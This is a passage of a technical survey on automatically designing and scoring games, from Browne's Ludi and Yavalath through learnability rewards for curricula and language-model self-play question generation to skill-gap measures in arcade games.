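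Keeping failures does not guarantee that the search will repair them. Ludi also produced Lammothm, in which players capture as in Go and try to connect opposite sides of a square board. Pieces also connect diagonally, which nearly ruins the game. Nelson and colleagues point out that deleting the one keyword that allows diagonal connections would have produced Gonnect, one of the best connection games known. Ludi never made that deletion. Nelson and colleagues suggest exploring the close neighbours of a promising game more thoroughly. This would suit cases like Lammothm, but the search would first have to rate the game as promising.

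Browne studied only the 19 games that passed the filter, so no one knows how many good ideas it rejected. He told Nathan that there could be brilliant mechanisms among the rejects, but that someone would have to see the games in play, not just read the rules, to find them.

### Yavalath

Yavalath uses a hexagonal board with five cells along each side. Players take turns placing a piece on any empty cell. A player who makes four in a row wins, and a player who makes three in a row without also making four loses.

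Under the losing rule, a player can't build a row of four by adding pieces from one end, because the third piece would lose the game. The player must instead leave a gap, for example by placing two pieces side by side and a third after an empty cell, and then fill the gap to complete the row. The opponent has to fill the gap first, and loses if that forced move completes three in a row of their own.

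Browne (2011) says in *Yavalath* that new players usually discover that a threat can make the opponent lose a turn, and soon afterwards that it can force the opponent to play somewhere harmful. A sequence of such threats lets a player plan ahead with some certainty, but it can backfire because a forced reply sometimes creates a threat of its own. In one puzzle Browne analyses, White has three moves that force a reply. Two of them lose because Black's reply forces White to make three in a row, while the third begins a winning sequence.

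The Spanish publisher Nestorgames released Yavalath and another of Ludi's games in July 2009, and advertised that a computer had invented Yavalath. In August 2011, Yavalath ranked 99th among 4,365 abstract games on BoardGameGeek, a website where players rate games. It ranked above backgammon (112th), Othello (267th) and checkers (553rd), but below chess (45th). In 2012 it helped Browne win gold at the Humies, an annual prize for evolutionary computation results that rival human work.

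The ranking shows that the people who tried Yavalath rated it more highly, on average, than other people rated checkers. Browne does not take it to mean that Yavalath is anywhere near as popular. Those who try a small publisher's abstract game are mostly enthusiasts, and Browne noticed that serious players took a strong interest in Yavalath's origin, which may have helped its rating. But casual players cared little about where it came from, and Nestorgames' owner, Néstor Romeral Andrés, found it the best game in his catalogue for attracting newcomers at conventions. One participant in Browne's survey played it for more than an hour, at first to beat the program and later just to explore the game.

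Other designers' responses are better evidence that the rule was new and worth having. Dieter Stein said he had worked on a similar idea on a square grid, where a player wins with five in a row but loses with four, and shelved it because he couldn't make it work. Others adapted the principle to new goals. In Cross, a player wins by connecting three sides of the board that don't touch each other but loses by connecting two opposite sides first. GAVEL's YavaGo later combined the principle with captures from Go.

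Yet Yavalath, as Ludi produced it, is broken: in 2011 Romeral Andrés pointed out that the first player can always win by starting near the centre and forming a small triangle with the first three pieces. The first player can then launch winning attacks from each side of the triangle, and the second player cannot block them all. By then people had played hundreds and perhaps thousands of games without noticing this. Finding the strategy by exhaustive search would have meant looking 13 moves ahead, through more than 10¹⁸ moves, which was far beyond Ludi's computer players.

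Browne admits that this was lucky, because Ludi would have filtered Yavalath out as unfair if it had found the win. Hom and Marks's winning game had a similar hidden flaw, but Yavalath is easy to repair. Since its release, players have used the swap rule, which lets the second player take over the first player's opening move. The first player therefore needs an opening that is neither too strong nor too weak, and Browne recommends playing two cells from the edge.

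The episode complicates the case for strict filters, because a stronger engine would have rejected Ludi's most successful game for a flaw that one additional rule removes. Browne proposed that future systems detect such cases and try standard remedies before discarding the game. Such a filter would need to distinguish an unfair opening from an unfair game, for example by measuring the balance again with the swap rule in force.

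### Ndengrod and the second survey

Ndengrod came first. Players place pieces on a hexagonal grid, capture enemy groups by surrounding them as in Go, and win with five in a row. Nestorgames published it as Pentalath, alongside Yavalath.

Ndengrod's two main rules interfere with each other, which produces interesting decisions. In Go, a player can often chase a group towards the edge of the board, threatening to capture it on every turn, while the opponent keeps it alive by adding one stone at a time. In Ndengrod, each added stone also lengthens a row. When the row reaches four, the attacker has to stop chasing and block the fifth piece, which lets the group escape. Nelson and colleagues consider Ndengrod deeper than Yavalath and the better game, but think it will always be less popular because its rules are more complicated.

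Ndengrod also works without Go's ko rule, which forbids moves that restore the previous position and so stops players from capturing and recapturing the same stone forever. On a square grid, two neighbouring points have no neighbour in common, so a single stone can capture another and then be captured in turn. Two touching hexagons always share a neighbour, so the stones surrounding a captured stone connect to the one that made the capture. Any recapture therefore has to take several stones at once, which does not restore the earlier position. Browne had not known about this property and later wrote a paper about it. He had not programmed Ludi to look for it. Ludi had combined surrounding with a hexagonal board and found that the result played well.

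The publisher moved Ndengrod to Yavalath's board so that the two games could share equipment. Players later found Ndengrod was better on Ludi's original board, a slanted four-sided shape whose sharp corners allow a wider range of tactics.

To test the score on new games, Browne asked some of the people from his first survey to compare the 19 playable games in pairs. The players and Ludi both ranked Ndengrod first, but Yavalath came second with the players and fourth with Ludi. Browne described the overall agreement as good in his 2012 prize presentation. A random ordering would put the players' two favourites in the top four only 3.5 per cent of the time.

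This is much better evidence than the fit to the original games, because nobody had used these 19 games to choose the measures or their weights. But the judges came from the same group whose tastes had shaped the formula, and they played against the same program that had produced the measurements. Browne told Nathan that people probably enjoy a game more against a competent opponent. If Ludi happened to play a game well, the game's measurements and human ratings could both improve. They would then agree even if the score reflected the program's skill more than the quality of the rules.

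The search was also a weak test of the fitted score. It evaluated only 1,389 games across three populations, and the simple playability filter accounted for most of the rejections. The aesthetic measures influenced which games became parents and ranked the final 19. Their success there does not show that they would remain reliable in a search through millions of working games.

### The pull towards rows

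Even this short search seemed to have begun to favour the kinds of game Ludi could handle. Making a row was the goal in 23 of the 79 starting games (29 per cent) and in 12 of the 19 playable games at the end (63 per cent).

Some of this may reflect real merit, since Ndengrod and Yavalath both belong to the group. But Browne suspected a bias, because Ludi played row-making games very well and, as he told Nathan, they were "by far the type of game that it preferred to evolve". Looking back at the survey's ranking of the original games, he thought some row-making games were ranked too high and some Hex variants too low.

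Skilled play can help a game at every stage of evaluation. A program that can make rows produces decisive games of reasonable length, so the rules pass the filter. The lead history is more meaningful because the advisors can identify who is ahead. The people in the survey also face a competent opponent. A connection game of equal quality has none of these advantages if the program plays it without a plan. The score therefore measures a game together with the program that plays it, and fitting the weights to human preferences does not separate the two when the humans play against that program.

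Ndengrod, the leading game, was also less original than its ranking suggests. It is close to Irensei, an existing game in which players try to make a row on a Go board and capture as in Go. Ludi had in effect rediscovered Irensei on a hexagonal grid. This supports the score, because it picked out a combination that a human designer had also found worthwhile. It is weaker evidence that the search could go beyond the games it started from. Yavalath, which players ranked second, is the better example of a new idea.

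An archive like GAVEL's would have kept row-making games from crowding out other kinds, but it would not have made Ludi better at playing connection games.

### Measures that Ludi left out

Computing time also limited what Ludi could reward. Puzzle quality, which estimates how readily a game gives rise to interesting puzzles, was one of the measures that agreed best with people's preferences. It comes close to Thompson's view of a game as a series of puzzles that the players set each other. But finding good puzzles takes a lot of searching, and Nathan reports that Browne dropped the measure from the evolutionary run because it took too long to compute.

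Yavalath turned out to be rich in puzzles of this sort, even though the score didn't measure them. One success doesn't show that leaving them out was harmless. The remaining measures were those Ludi could calculate for hundreds of games in two weeks, so its search could optimize only for the qualities they captured.

Later researchers took up single qualities from Browne's list more often than the whole formula. In *Finding Noble Uncertainty, A Study of Uncertainty in Games*, Van Loo measures uncertainty first by differences in strength between game-playing programs, and then by game refinement theory, which relates a game's appeal to the number of choices and the length of play. Van Loo reports promising results with both methods and says they are easy to apply to many games because they use programs in place of human players. The first method concerns how far skill decides the result, whereas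 Browne's measure concerns how long the result stays open during a single game. For example, a game decided by a coin toss at the end would stay open until the last moment, but skill would have no effect on the result.

Browne carried some of the original measures over to Ludii, Ludi's much more general successor. In the forum thread *Ludii Evolutionary Algorithm Pipeline Question* (2022), a user asked how much each measure had influenced the games that Ludi generated. Browne replied that the Ludii versions of the measures were incomplete and that nobody had tested them extensively.

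## Rewarding games that can be learned

Ludi's lead histories show how a single game unfolds, but not whether a player gets better with practice, which is central to Thompson's idea of depth. In 2008 Julian Togelius and Jürgen Schmidhuber tried to measure this improvement directly by scoring each game with a program that learns to play it. They drew on one theory of why people enjoy games and another of how to make a machine curious.

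### Fun and curiosity as learning

The game designer Raph Koster argued in *A Theory of Fun for Game Design* (2004) that the fun of a game is the pleasure of learning it. Players look for patterns, enjoy getting better at using them, and lose interest when they have nothing left to learn. Adults give up tic-tac-toe because they know how to force a draw. A game that is too hard to make sense of can also be boring, because players who find no pattern in it have nothing to practise.

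Schmidhuber, a computer scientist, came to a similar view while trying to build curious machines. Such a machine contains a predictor, which guesses what the machine will observe next. One way to make it explore is to reward it for prediction errors, because these are large in unfamiliar places. But the errors are also large wherever events are random, so a machine with this reward will settle in front of a television showing static. In 1991 Schmidhuber proposed rewarding improvement in prediction instead:

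reward = error before learning − error after learning,

with both errors measured on the same observations.

Suppose a machine can watch either of two lamps. One alternates between on and off, and the other is on or off at random. The machine predicts the probability that the lamp will be on, and its error is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome. At first it predicts 0.5 for both lamps, an error of 0.25. It soon learns the alternating lamp, and that error falls to 0, while the error on the random lamp stays at 0.25 at best. A machine rewarded for error would watch the random lamp forever. A machine rewarded for improvement would get no reward from the random lamp and a total of 0.25 from the alternating one, after which it could get more only by finding something new to learn.

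### A learner inside the score

Togelius and Schmidhuber applied these ideas to simple arcade games. Every game took place on the same 15×15 grid with a few walls. The player moved one agent up, down, left or right, one cell at a time. The grid also held red, green and blue objects that Togelius called "things", because each game's rules determined whether they were food, enemies or something else.

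The program stored a game as a list of integers that set the following rules:

- how many things of each colour there are, and whether they move at random, clockwise or counter-clockwise
- what happens when two things, or a thing and the agent, meet in one cell: the player may gain or lose a point, and either party may die or jump elsewhere
- how many points the player needs to win, and how much time they have.

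A basic version of Pac-Man fits this scheme. Red things disappear and give a point when the agent touches them, while green things wander at random and kill the agent.

To score a game, the program first played it with random moves. If the average result was above 0.3, the game scored −1, because a player could do well without skill. Otherwise, a second evolutionary search bred small neural networks to play the game. The best result they had reached after 100 generations became the game's score:

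F = −1 if R > 0.3, and F = B₁₀₀ otherwise,

where R is the average result of random play and B₁₀₀ is the best result of any network by generation 100. Togelius used a learner because no existing program could play every game that the rules allowed.

### The level reached and the progress made

Togelius wanted games that a novice can't win but can gradually learn to win, which means a smooth learning curve. The formula uses only the end of that curve. Here are two invented games, with 1 as the highest possible result:

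| Game | Best result in generation 1 | Best result by generation 100 | Progress | Score F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered at once | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Learned slowly | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

Koster's and Schmidhuber's theories both favour the slowly learned game, in which there is still more to learn after 100 generations, but the formula ranks it second.

The test with random moves doesn't reliably remove the first kind of game, because a random player can lose a very easy game. After 20 moves on an open grid, a random player is on average only about four cells from where it started. A network that always chooses "up" can cross the board in 14 moves, and an untrained network may do this by chance. A game that only requires steady movement could therefore pass the test and receive the highest score.

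Subtracting the result in generation 1 would put the two games in the right order. But it would still give a high score to a game with a single trick, where the networks achieve nothing for 60 generations and then suddenly win. To reward a smooth curve, the score would have to include the results from the generations in between.

The formula can also reward luck. Suppose that every player has a one-in-five chance of winning a game, whatever they do, and that 30 networks each play it five times per generation. Random play averages 0.2, so the game passes the first test. Over 100 generations, some network will almost certainly win at least four of its five games, and the game will score 0.8 or more even though no network has learned anything. Testing each network over many more games would reduce the problem. Schmidhuber's theory was meant to avoid rewarding noise, but the formula leaves out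 the part of the theory that does this.

### Easy games for a weak learner

The winnable games that the search produced were very easy, such as red/green suicide. The networks were small and had only 100 generations to learn, so they could not win harder games. A game that a person might enjoy mastering over an afternoon would have scored about as badly as an impossible one.

Koster noticed the same thing in *Researchers work on procedural fun*. He wrote that the games with the highest scores were the easiest to win, whereas the fun ones would lie between easy and impossible. He thought details such as starting conditions and time limits kept the games from being fun. Togelius replied that he was working on a longer paper with better learning algorithms, which he hoped would lead to better games.

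With a stronger learner, harder games could get high scores, but the formula still wouldn't rank them above easy ones. A game that takes 90 generations to master and one that takes none would both score 1. The search would probably find more of the easy ones, because fewer rules have to fit together to make them.

Browne worried that simulated players might have habits that humans don't, and the same concern applies to simulated players that learn. Togelius asked whether the search learned games as people do and whether people would prefer the high-scoring games, but he had not yet tested either question. He described the evolved games as "none of them very interesting" and presented them as evidence only that the method could run.

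Later researchers mostly compared ready-made players of different strengths instead of training a player from scratch for each candidate game. The idea of rewarding what a learner can learn had more influence on AI training, where the goal is the learner's progress, so researchers don't have to assume that the learner resembles a human player.

### Estimating learnability from the success rate

Someone who trains an agent to find its way through mazes has to choose which mazes it practises on. Training it on each candidate to see how much it improves would take too long. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, estimate this from the agent's present performance. If the agent solves a level in a fraction p of its attempts, they define the level's learnability as

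p(1 − p).

The factor p is how often the agent solves a level and so has a success to learn from. The factor 1 − p is the room left for improvement. Their product is 0 for levels that the agent always or never solves, and it peaks at 0.25 when p = 0.5. At p = 0.95 it is 0.95 × 0.05, or 0.0475, and it is the same at p = 0.05. By this measure, a level that the agent solves half the time is worth more than five times as much practice as one it solves 95 per cent or 5 per cent of the time.

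Earlier work by Tzannetos and colleagues supports the formula in two simple learning settings, where choosing the task with the highest p(1 − p) gives the largest expected improvement at each step. The product is also the variance of a result that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so it measures how inconsistent the agent's results are.

Inconsistency predicts progress only if it comes from incomplete skill. If a level ends with a fair coin toss, p stays at 0.5 however long the agent practises, so the level keeps the highest possible learnability. This is the same problem as with the random lamp. Rutherford and colleagues avoid it by limiting their method to deterministic tasks that the agent either wins or loses.

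### What earlier curriculum scores tracked

Before this work, the most successful methods for choosing practice levels aimed to maximize regret, which is the difference between a perfect player's result and the current agent's. Maximizing regret avoids impossible levels, because a perfect player fails them too. But calculating regret requires a perfect player for every level, so researchers used approximations. One of these, MaxMC, is the agent's best result so far on a level minus the result it predicts for itself, averaged over the steps of an attempt.

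A bad prediction can make this number misleading. Suppose an agent always solves a maze, for a result of 1, but predicts only 0.6 because it can't see the whole map. The maze gets 0.4, even though the agent has mastered it. A maze that the agent solves half the time also gets 0.4 if the agent again predicts 0.6. MaxMC therefore partly measures prediction error, which Schmidhuber had rejected as a reward for curiosity.

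Rutherford and colleagues tested the approximations on 2,500 levels of a robot navigation task, spread evenly from levels the agent never solved to levels it always solved. MaxMC did not correlate with learnability and correlated slightly with the success rate. Another common approximation correlated weakly with learnability, but its values varied so much that mastered levels often ranked alongside useful ones. The agents had been spending much of their training on levels they could already solve.

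Rutherford and colleagues' replacement method samples thousands of random levels, estimates the agent's success rate p on each, and keeps those with the highest p(1 − p). By default, half of the practice levels come from this collection and half are new random ones. The program rebuilds the collection regularly, so levels drop out once the agent has mastered them.

The comparison used 10,000 generated, solvable levels and focused on those where each agent did worst. Agents trained on levels chosen for learnability were the most robust on these levels in the single-robot task and in two kinds of grid world. With one robot, all the methods did about equally well on average over the full set, so the gain was on each agent's worst levels. With several robots, learnability beat a random choice of levels, which the earlier scores had not done.

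Rutherford and colleagues also tried a score of 1 − p, which favours the levels the agent fails most often. It did as well as learnability when they used it only on levels they knew were solvable. Without that restriction it performed poorly, because it selected impossible levels.

### A model that sets its own tasks

Picking the best of many random levels works only if enough of them are valid, and Rutherford and colleagues warn that the method may fail when the space of tasks is very large. A language model can write tasks instead. Since 2025, researchers have trained language models by rewarding them for writing problems that a model can solve only some of the time.

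Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, use a single model both to propose programming tasks and to solve them. It writes a short program and an input, and Python runs the program to find the output. The model then has to infer one of these from the others: the output, an input that would produce it, or the program itself from a set of examples. Python checks the answer. For a task that the model solves in a fraction p of its attempts, the reward for proposing it is

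0 if p = 0 or p = 1, and 1 − p otherwise.

Zhao and colleagues describe the favoured tasks as moderately difficult, but their formula gives the highest reward to a task the model solved only once. Very hard tasks still earn little on average, because the model usually fails every attempt and the reward is then 0. With n attempts, the expected reward is (1 − p) − (1 − p)ⁿ. For eight attempts this is highest at p = 0.26, so the reward favours harder tasks than p(1 − p) does.

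Running the code deals with two problems in earlier scores. A task with no correct answer can't enter the training set, because the program must run without an error and return something. A task that depends on chance is unlikely to enter, because Python runs each program twice and rejects it if the outputs differ, though a program that tosses one fair coin would still pass this check half the time.

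The method raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on programming and mathematics tests from 39.8 to 46.8, without any tasks written by people. Most of this gain did not depend on the reward for good tasks. When Zhao and colleagues trained the model only to solve tasks, not to propose them, it still reached 45.4. To encourage variety, the model normally sees some of its earlier tasks and an instruction to write something different. This mattered more than the reward, since the average was only 43.8 without the earlier tasks.

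### Agreement in place of correctness

Most questions don't come with a program that checks the answer. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, used the solver's own agreement as a substitute. They made two copies of a language model, a challenger that writes mathematics questions and a solver that answers them. The solver answers each question ten times, and the most common answer becomes the official one. If a fraction p̂ of the answers agree with it, the challenger's reward for uncertainty is

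1 − 2|p̂ − ½|.

The challenger's reward for each question drops by the share of the batch taken up by similar questions, but never below 0. The solver then trains on the questions for which three to seven of the ten answers agreed, and is rewarded for giving the official answer. The challenger trains while the solver stays fixed, and then they swap.

The next table compares the three formulas. The first column gives the share of answers that are correct, except for R-Zero, where it gives the share that agree.

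| Share | p(1 − p) | Absolute Zero | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Huang and colleagues justify their formula with a result about learning potential that involves p(1 − p), which also peaks at one half. But that argument holds only if p is the rate of correct answers. Suppose the solver gives the same wrong answer five times out of ten, the right answer three times and other answers twice. The challenger receives the full reward for uncertainty, and training then makes the solver more likely to give the wrong answer.

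At first the method worked well. Three rounds raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average score on mathematics tests by 6.49 points. The questions became harder, as intended. A solver saved after the first round answered 59 per cent of that round's questions correctly, but only 47 per cent of the third round's. But over the same rounds, the share of official answers that were right, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the reference, fell from 79 to 69 to 63 per cent.

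Huang and colleagues found that performance declined after a few more rounds in every size of model they tested. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked after one round, and the 4-billion model after three. Wrong answers alone don't explain when the decline began. In a separate check, the smallest model began to decline when 71 per cent of its official answers were still right, while the 4-billion model kept improving until only 49 per cent were. Huang and colleagues suspected that the models were also losing variety or amplifying their own biases.

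Other researchers have since found a similar decline. In *Learning What to Practice* (2026), a solver whose challenger explored freely peaked in the third round. The accuracy of its official answers fell from 83 per cent in the first round to 65 per cent in the fifth. A solver trained with a memory of earlier errors and skills got 72 per cent right on the same questions. The paper's full method improved for five rounds but declined in the next two.

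### Questions without answers

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, reran R-Zero and examined the questions its challenger wrote. They sampled 200 questions per round and had a stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol, judge whether each was valid. Questions were invalid if they left out a necessary condition, contradicted themselves or used an ambiguous definition. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5 per cent in the first round to 39.5 per cent in the fifth.

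The filter on agreement made this worse. Only 27.6 per cent of the fifth-round questions that passed it were valid, although Huang and colleagues had expected it to remove badly posed questions because answers to them would rarely agree. The likely reason is that a badly posed question often splits the solver's answers among a few interpretations, producing moderate agreement, which earns the challenger a high reward and gets the question through the filter. More practice cannot settle which interpretation is right. The filter did help somewhat, since the solver did worse without it.

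To test whether invalid questions do harm, Li and colleagues trained the same base model on two sets of 1,273 questions. The sets shared 766 valid questions. The remaining 507 were invalid in one set, and in the other GPT-5.6-Sol had repaired them while changing their difficulty as little as possible. The model trained on the repaired set averaged 49.9 on seven mathematics tests, compared with 46.5 for the model trained on the set with invalid questions.

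The challenger's questions also became more repetitive. The five most common types made up 17 per cent of the training set in the first round and 69 per cent by the fifth. R-Zero's penalty for repetition did not detect this because it compares wording, and a challenger can rephrase a problem or change its numbers without changing what the solver has to do. In one sample, the penalty divided the most common type into 22 groups. If a type fills 40 per cent of a batch, each of its questions should lose 0.4 of its reward, but if the type is divided evenly into 22 groups, each question loses less than 0.02.

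By the tenth round, the R-Zero solver's average score had fallen from a peak of 49.1 to 34.6, below the untrained model's 46.2. Even on valid questions, only 2 per cent of R-Zero's official answers were right.

### Attempts to repair the reward

Some later systems change how they measure difficulty. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Selvendran and Zhang (2026) point out that a single solver's uncertainty disappears once it becomes confident, even if it is wrong. They add a reward for disagreement among three solvers, two of which are the same model at different levels of randomness, while the third is a different model. The extra reward is the entropy of the three solvers' most common answers, a measure of how evenly the answers are spread, divided by its maximum. It is 0 if all three agree, 0.58 if two agree, and 1 if they all differ.

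This raised the average on three sets of competition problems by 1.34 points over R-Zero, but the result on easier school problems fell by 0.6. Selvendran and Zhang tested it for only one round and say they don't know whether it prevents the later collapse. It may not, because an ambiguous question can also make three solvers disagree, and Selvendran and Zhang don't report how many of the new questions were valid.

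*Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (2026) does not train the challenger, which removes one way for questions to drift towards whatever earns a reward. It still treats the solver's combined answers as correct, so the solver can still train on its own mistakes. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), which trains models to use tools on images, objects to using uncertainty as the measure because it "captures only how confused the solver is", and not whether a problem would teach the solver anything about using tools.

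Li and colleagues' own system, R-Quest, keeps the reward for uncertainty but adds two conditions. Before the rounds begin, the solver learns to reply "invalid" to badly posed questions, using examples that GPT-5.6-Sol has labelled. Let u be the share of the solver's replies that call a new question invalid, and s the share that agree on the most common answer when the solver then tries to solve it. The challenger's reward is

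½ − u if u > ½, and g × min(s, 1 − s) otherwise,

so a question that most replies reject earns a negative reward. The factor g is 1 if the question is new and 0 if it repeats another. To decide this, a fixed copy of the original model compares the question with eight others from the same batch and looks for the same underlying task. If a fraction f of the batch is of the same type, the question passes with a probability of about (1 − f)⁸. This is 43 per cent when f is a tenth, but only 6 per cent when f is three tenths.

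R-Quest reached its best average, 51.9, in the tenth and last round. From the fourth round on, at least 94.5 per cent of its questions were valid. Performance collapsed in the later rounds without the validity check, but declined only mildly without the repetition check. A stricter repetition check, with 16 comparisons instead of eight, produced more varied questions but a weaker solver. Li and colleagues suggest that the stricter check blocked harder versions of familiar problems, which a learner also needs.

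R-Quest did not solve the problem of wrong answers, since only 55 per cent of its official answers to valid questions were right in the tenth round. Its success also depended on a stronger model, which supplied the initial examples from which the solver learned to recognize invalid questions.

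## Measuring depth by the gap between strong and weak players

Comparing existing players takes less computation than training a new one for every candidate game. In a game of skill, strong players should do better than weak ones. In snakes and ladders, where nobody makes a choice, all players do equally well. The gap between strong and weak players is therefore a rough substitute for Thompson's depth, the number of classes of human players a game can separate.

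### Seven players on arcade games

A relative algorithm performance profile is the pattern of results that a fixed set of programs gets on one game. *General Video Game Evaluation Using Relative Algorithm Performance Profiles* (Nielsen, Barros and colleagues, 2015) tested whether the performance gap between good and bad programs is larger in well-designed games than in poorly designed ones.

They used the General Video Game AI framework, a research platform for arcade games written in the Video Game Description Language. A player receives the positions of the objects but not the rules, though it can simulate the effects of an action before choosing it. Games lasted at most 800 steps, and players had 50 milliseconds per step to choose an action.

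Seven players took part. DoNothing never acts, and Random acts at random. Two players look one step ahead. One evaluates the result using only points and wins, while the other also uses the positions of certain characters and objects. A genetic algorithm evolves sequences of actions, and MCTS searches a tree of them. Explorer, which Nielsen and colleagues designed for the framework's arcade games, records where it has been, favors new places, and simulates actions repeatedly to allow for chance.

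The researchers compared 18 games designed by people, mostly adaptations of classics such as Pac-Man and Frogger, with mutated versions of those games and with games assembled at random. Each collision rule had a 25 per cent chance of mutating. The researchers removed games that ran too slowly or in which no player ever scored or won, which left 146 of the 200 mutated games and 65 of the 400 random ones. The table gives each player's share of wins.

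| Player | Designed games | Mutated games | Random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explorer | 45% | 31% | 26% |
| MCTS | 25% | 15% | 28% |
| Genetic algorithm | 15% | 13% | 25% |
| One step, points only | 8% | 10% | 22% |
| One step, with positions | 11% | 19% | 20% |
| Random | 6% | 11% | 21% |
| DoNothing | 6% | 10% | 18% |

Explorer leads DoNothing by 39 percentage points in the designed games, 21 in the mutated games and 7 in the random games, as the hypothesis predicts. DoNothing, which never acts, wins 18 per cent of the random games, and Nielsen and colleagues suggest treating its success as a separate sign of bad design.

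The order is different for other pairs of players. MCTS leads Random by 19 points in the designed games, but by only 4 in the mutated games and 7 in the random ones. By this measure, mutated versions of Pac-Man and Frogger are worse than games with random rules. Nielsen and colleagues built Explorer to play the designed games, which may also partly explain its large lead in them.

The choice of games also favored the hypothesis. The framework had 20 designed games, and Nielsen and colleagues dropped two because all the players scored about the same or only one player could raise its score. But the hypothesis predicts a flat profile for a bad game, so these two designed games may have been evidence against it. The researchers didn't ask people to rate the games and instead assumed that designed games are better on average than random ones. That is surely right, but this kind of test can show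 only that the gap separates coherent rules from incoherent ones.

### Evolving games towards a wide gap

In a follow-up, Nielsen, Barros and colleagues, in *Towards generating arcade game rules with VGDL*, turned the gap into a score and let evolution raise it. The strong player was DeepSearch, a new program that had beaten all the others, and the weak player was DoNothing. If their average results are a and b, the relative difference is

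|a − b| / max(a, b).

The researchers calculated this once for points and once for wins. With these two features alone, 12 of 13 designed arcade games scored the maximum of 1. The other, Dig Dug, scored 0.5 because DeepSearch never won it.

Many designed games reach the maximum because DoNothing hardly ever scores in them, and when b is 0, the relative difference is 1 for any a above 0. A game that DeepSearch wins once in ten attempts gets the same score as one it always wins. The maximum also went to 23 of 130 mutated games and 4 of 400 random ones. The score can therefore reject most random games, but it cannot rank the games that reach the maximum.

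Early runs gave high scores to several kinds of bad game, so Nielsen and colleagues added two checks:

f = (RD_points + RD_wins + q + v) / 4.

RD is the relative difference. The term q is −1 if a player can win in fewer than 50 steps and 1 otherwise. The term v is 1 if players can both win and lose the game, and −1 otherwise.

Nielsen and colleagues evolved 54 games, 46 of which scored above 0.98, but they judged that none was of reasonably high quality. Evolution had often removed the original game's main challenge, for example by letting the player walk through walls or by making enemies harmless. In one descendant of Boulder Dash, a game about collecting gems among falling rocks, the gems stay in place after being collected, so the player can stand on one for a second and then head for the exit. The player can also kill some enemies by pushing boulders into them, but those enemies are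 now harmless. These changes don't narrow the gap, because DeepSearch can still reach the exit and DoNothing can't.

In other games the result hardly depended on the player's actions, which the score should have prevented. Nielsen and colleagues blame the small sample of six playthroughs per player. If every player has an 11 per cent chance of winning a game, whatever it does, there is about a one-in-four chance that in six playthroughs each, DeepSearch wins at least once and DoNothing never does. The game then gets full marks for wins. A search that tests hundreds of games will find many that get these marks by chance.

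More playthroughs would help, but one can take 40 seconds at 50 milliseconds per step. Playing each of 50 games six times can take more than three hours, and evolution needs many such rounds. Nielsen and colleagues proposed first weeding out obviously bad games with fast, simple players, as GAVEL later did. *Best Agent Identification for General Game Playing* (2025) still describes testing players in this framework as inherently noisy and time-consuming, partly because many of the games contain random events.

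Many of the evolved games also required superhuman reactions. The simulated players could change direction at every step, and the score did not penalize games that only work at that speed. The researchers suggested limiting how often a simulated player can change its decision.

### Tuning a space battle

*Evolving Game Skill-Depth using General Video Game AI Agents* (Liu, Togelius and colleagues, 2017) avoided most incoherent games by keeping one game's rules fixed and changing only its numbers. In this game, two spaceships fight for 500 steps. A ship gains 100 points for a hit and loses a set number of points for each missile it fires, and the ship with more points at the end wins. The search could vary the missile penalty, the missile's speed, the delay between shots, and the ship's top speed and thrust. There were 14,400 possible combinations.

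The strong player was MCTS with about 350 iterations per move. Its opponent turned on the spot and fired whenever it could. Each combination's score was the share of games that MCTS won, with a draw counting as half a win.

Liu and colleagues first played every combination 69 times, so they knew roughly what the search should find. MCTS won between 20 and 100 per cent of its games, depending on the combination. It won less than 100 per cent in more than 5,000 combinations, which apparently leaves thousands of others tied at the maximum.

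During a search, 69 games per combination would be too slow. If the program plays each combination r times and the true win rate is p, the standard error of the measured rate is

√(p(1 − p)/r).

For a true win rate of 0.9, the standard error of the measured rate is about 0.13 with 5 games and 0.04 with 50. But a budget of 5,000 games allows 1,000 measurements of 5 games each, or only 100 of 50.

Liu and colleagues compared different values of r over 1,000 runs of a local search that changes one number at a time. With small samples, the search got close to the best combinations sooner but did not settle on them. Large samples slowed the search at first but gave better results by the end. They recommend starting with small samples and increasing their size as the search proceeds.

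Their search also corrects for lucky scores. Whenever it tests a new combination, it also replays the current best one and updates the best one's average with the result. A combination that took the lead by luck will usually lose it after a few more tests. GAVEL has no such correction, so lucky scores accumulate in its archive.

Averaging removes noise, but it doesn't show why the strong player wins. Some of the highest-scoring combinations simply set a very large point penalty for firing missiles. The weak player, a rotating ship, keeps firing regardless, so MCTS can win by staying out of range. If the penalty is 100 points per missile and the ship fires every nine steps, it loses about 5,500 points in a game. The gap is wide only because of this flaw in the weak player, and a person could win this version without firing a shot.

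Other high-scoring combinations had cheap, slow missiles and agile ships. MCTS coasted out of range, turned towards its opponent while passing, fired a salvo and flew on. Liu and colleagues thought these versions really were deeper because they allowed skilful play, but the score did not distinguish them from the versions with expensive missiles.

Using the same program at two strengths is one way to avoid exploiting a particular opponent's flaw. Liu and colleagues added ship size as a sixth parameter, which raised the total to 72,000 combinations, and matched MCTS against copies with half or twice as many iterations. In the versions tuned for 350 iterations against 175, the weaker copy won 81 to 92 per cent of its games against a random player, so these versions reward skill at more than one level. Both levels are low by human standards, however, since a reasonable human player could beat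 the original programs in many versions of the game.

### Why one gap is weak evidence

Beating a random opponent takes very little skill. In tic-tac-toe, a careful player who moves first can open in a corner, and then only a reply in the centre avoids a forced loss. A random player who happens to find that reply must still make several more correct moves. The careful player can win 95 games out of 96 on average and draw the other. MCTS also beats a random player almost every time at Go. GAVEL measures depth as the share of games that MCTS wins against a random player, so Go would score near the maximum, and so would tic-tac-toe when MCTS moves first.

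Adding a player of medium strength separates the two games. *General Video Game AI* (2018), a survey of research on the framework, describes a score for versions of the space battle that uses the average points of three players:

min(strong − medium, medium − weak).

In tic-tac-toe, a medium and a strong player would both play perfectly, so the gap between them would be 0, and so would the score. Any fixed trio of players can still miss depth that only a player stronger than all three would reveal.

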